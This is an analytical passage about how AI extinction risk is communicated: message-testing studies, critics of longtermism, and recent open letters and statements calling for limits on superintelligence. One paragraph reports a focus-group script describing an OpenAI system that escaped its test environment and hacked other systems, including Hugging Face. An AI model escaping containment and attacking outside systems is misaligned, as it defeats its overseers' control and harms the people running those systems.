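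Suppose a careers adviser tells a student that AI might kill everyone he knows, and that he should work on it rather than on malaria. What she says about AI may be true, but she misleads him if she would recommend malaria without counting future people. He will think her ranking follows from the deaths of people alive today, and will rely on a comparison she wouldn't make on his values. Leaving future people out misleads nobody if her ranking would be the same without them.

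The objection therefore applies to the priority claim but hardly to the concern claim, because someone who says only that AI might kill us and deserves attention isn't ranking causes. Lifland cared most about honesty towards people who might do the work, was less sure about donors, and was less sure still about policymakers. His lower certainty about donors is odd, because a donor choosing between AI research and bed nets makes the comparison that the omission distorts. His doubt about policymakers is easier to defend, because they can judge a safety rule by its costs and benefits without knowing which cause its supporters rank first.

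A commenter under Lifland's post suggested an easy remedy: opening with the near danger, which matters most and which people receive best, and mentioning future generations a few steps later as a further reason. The commenter who found longtermism easier to sell also thought it most honest to be upfront about both the philosophy and the forecasts. Another reader disliked MacAskill's talk of spreading "memes" because it sounded like tricking people into believing something.

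### What do message tests show?

People who disagree about which message to use tend to think their own is more persuasive. In *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alexander describes this in a dispute between moderate AI safety advocates and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants AI companies to stop. Each side says what it honestly believes and also thinks, "coincidentally", that its own message is better public relations. The moderates expect caution to preserve their access to government and industry, while MIRI expects the public to respond to plain speaking. Only tests on real audiences can settle which message works better.

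MacAskill cited some unpublished or hard-to-find results when he answered Alexander in 2022. Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated public, and three did best. One said the pandemic had shown the need to prepare for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another said the odds of one's children or grandchildren facing some such threat were uncomfortably high, and the third stressed a good future for our children's grandchildren. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better as terms than "existential risk". AI came last when people said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, though MacAskill didn't think this result was very informative. He gave no sample sizes. He concluded that longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular, but a reader pointed out that two of the three best messages were mainly about risk.

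In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies under the title *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*. In the first, about 1,400 American adults rated how much they liked various causes, each described in a milder or a more contentious way. Some read that AI work meant making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and others that it meant preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. People generally liked a cause less when its description was more contentious, but mentioning the possible destruction of humanity made no difference for work on pandemics.

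The second study tested names and descriptions on about 2,100 Americans. "Longtermism" did badly whether people saw the word, an explanation of it or both, and more people chose it as their least favourite than any other item. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in every version. In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and reducing global catastrophic risk highest, and longtermism far below everything else. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would choose the next-lowest item, effective giving, over longtermism.

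These results seem to contradict the ones MacAskill cited, but the wording may explain the difference. The 2022 messages mentioned children and grandchildren, while the description of longtermism that Americans read in 2024 referred to influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". People may care about their descendants but find the year 4000 too remote. Rethink Priorities warns against generalizing from a single wording. Its American studies also described fields of work, so they can't show how people react when told that AI may kill them.

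The pilots support MacAskill's view that nobody can reliably guess what will persuade people. Before Rethink Priorities released the results, traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on six of the comparisons and got four wrong. They gave a 72% chance that the British would prefer effective giving to AI safety.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to testing the near-term argument itself. They wanted to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, so on 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages about AI on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

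One explanation in the paper is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, which would make the message too personal. Another is that people engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, which would make it not personal enough. A vivid example might help if the second explanation is right, but it might drive people further away if the first is. The method measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still convince many people.

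Trippenbach and colleagues remark that people in AI safety, apparently including themselves, are unusual in having acted on early warnings of mortal danger. They recommend building support for regulation through worries about jobs and children instead. MacAskill's objection applies more strongly to this plan than to Nanda's. A voter who joins a campaign because she fears for her job may be satisfied by retraining grants and unemployment pay, which would not stop an AI system from killing her.

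A vivid example did seem to help in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which liberal and conservative men and women reacted to messages about AI. In July the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the script described how OpenAI's system had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

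Engagious rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds and doesn't report how many people took part, so the improvement can't all be credited to Hugging Face. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that one can persuade people of the policy claim without frightening them about extinction. They also disbelieved many of the promises about health and long life in a script that argued against regulation. If most people react this way, MacAskill's new accelerationists will be rarer among the general public than in Silicon Valley.

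Audiences differ in other ways that these tests barely explored. A psychology professor who commented on Alexander's post suspected that warnings of doom exhaust some people, who would respond better to a hopeful picture of the future. He also pointed out that someone who expects an eternal afterlife may not find the death of everyone she knows so frightening. (A commenter who had grown up in a church thought that Christians would respond better to the idea of stewardship than to arithmetic about souls.)

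Direct warnings about extinction also have some public support. In a survey that Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* follows up, 59% of Americans agreed with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the reasons people gave for disagreeing, 23.4% included rejecting the idea that AI would cause extinction, and others mentioned more urgent threats. Agreeing with a statement in a survey takes much less conviction than signing a petition, which may explain why the extinction theme did so badly in 2025.

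None of this suggests that skilled marketers devised the near-term argument. Nanda and Alexander had only their intuitions in 2022, and a campaigner who cared only about persuasion would now probably talk about jobs and children first. The people who still begin with extinction mostly seem to do so because they believe it.

### Critics who see hidden longtermism

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the harshest version of the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares, who run MIRI, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that the book hides their real aim, a future in which digital beings replace humans and spread through space. On Torres's reading, they count such successors as part of the "humanity" they want to save from extinction, so humanity would not be extinct in their sense if our species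 died out after creating the right successors.

Torres has some evidence for this. MIRI said in a 2024 report that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligent beings who cared about each other and had fun, although he insisted that nobody faces this choice. A reviewer in Arc who rejects these hopes for posthuman successors also thinks that the book plays them down to build a coalition, but still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the argument for that reason.

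Torres doesn't dismiss it either. Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. So Torres accepts a central premise of the near-term argument without sharing any of the motives in question. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* rightly argues that the only question that matters about such a book is whether its central claim is correct.

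Motives matter for other questions, though. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares want one that lasts until people know how to build it safely. The two sides can campaign together now, but they will split if a company offers good evidence that its system is safe. A supporter who joined to protect her children may then wish she had known which side she was on. Motives also affect how far to trust someone's forecasts. A person who has spent decades expecting superintelligence may overestimate how soon it will come, even if he is honest.

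Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru group longtermism, effective altruism, transhumanism and several related outlooks under the acronym "TESCREAL". Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the label is informative. The label may help a historian trace who influenced whom, but it can't show that a premise is false, and it fits Nanda badly.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, offers a more careful criticism. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that concern about extinction looks neutral because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. But they say that multiplying a 1% chance of it by an almost infinite number of future people makes it outweigh any present injustice. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they object that the 1% is only a personal judgement, and they add that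 such calculations leave out rights and dignity.

The first objection does not apply to the near-term argument, which counts only people now alive. The objection about probabilities applies to both arguments. The objection about rights applies to the near-term argument when it relies on adding up expected deaths, but not to Russell's complaint that companies are risking people's lives without their consent. Loi and colleagues make a similar distinction, since they accept that future people matter and reject only the calculations that usually come with that claim.

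They also suspect that extinction warnings suit the AI industry. On this view, the industry keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't, while the warnings draw attention away from the harm its products do now. University of Zurich researchers tested the claim about attention in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that people who read about catastrophic risks remained just as aware of present ones. The experiments measured what individuals worry about, so funders and legislators could still be neglecting present harms. Warnings also stop suiting the industry when they come with a demand that companies abandon their main product.

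### The grounds in recent public texts

Such demands have become common, and they rest on more than one moral ground. The publisher describes Yudkowsky and Soares' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025) as an urgent warning that the race to build superhuman AI "will end humanity unless we change course", and says companies may well build it within years or decades. This is the near-term argument at its simplest, with a probability far above Nanda's 1%. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say, in a line quoted by Truthdig, that humanity should not "be replaced by something bleak". The near-term argument doesn't depend on what comes after us, so this worry is at least partly about the long future.

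The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for going ahead. Its introductory paragraph lists people becoming economically obsolete and losing freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then threats to national security and, last, possible human extinction. It doesn't mention future generations. Most of the list concerns how living people will be treated, and the condition about public support is close to the consent argument.

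Signatories have given similar reasons. In The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*, Stuart Russell calls the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could well cause extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, objects that superintelligence is a goal "determined by a privileged few", an objection that would apply even if the technology were fairly safe.

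According to the Future of Life Institute, almost 65,000 people soon signed, including eight Nobel laureates. The list of grounds shows what the organizers thought so many people could agree on, but it can't show the organizers' own reasons. They might have left out future generations because their own concern doesn't depend on them, or because mentioning them would have reduced the number of signatures.

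*Pacing the Frontier* is an open letter of July 2026 from inside the AI companies. Willison (2026) quotes its central request, that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its stated worry is that competition will push companies ahead while AI systems increasingly do the research that improves AI. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it opens by saying AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. He counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

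People with opposite views about how fast AI should be developed can sign such a letter. Someone who wants AI to produce new medicine in time to help her parents can also want a way to slow down in an emergency, and so can a longtermist. Zvi welcomed the letter because it raised his hope "that we will manage to not die". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories want the tools ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They haven't had to agree on when it would be necessary, or on how many years of delay they would accept for the sake of people not yet born.
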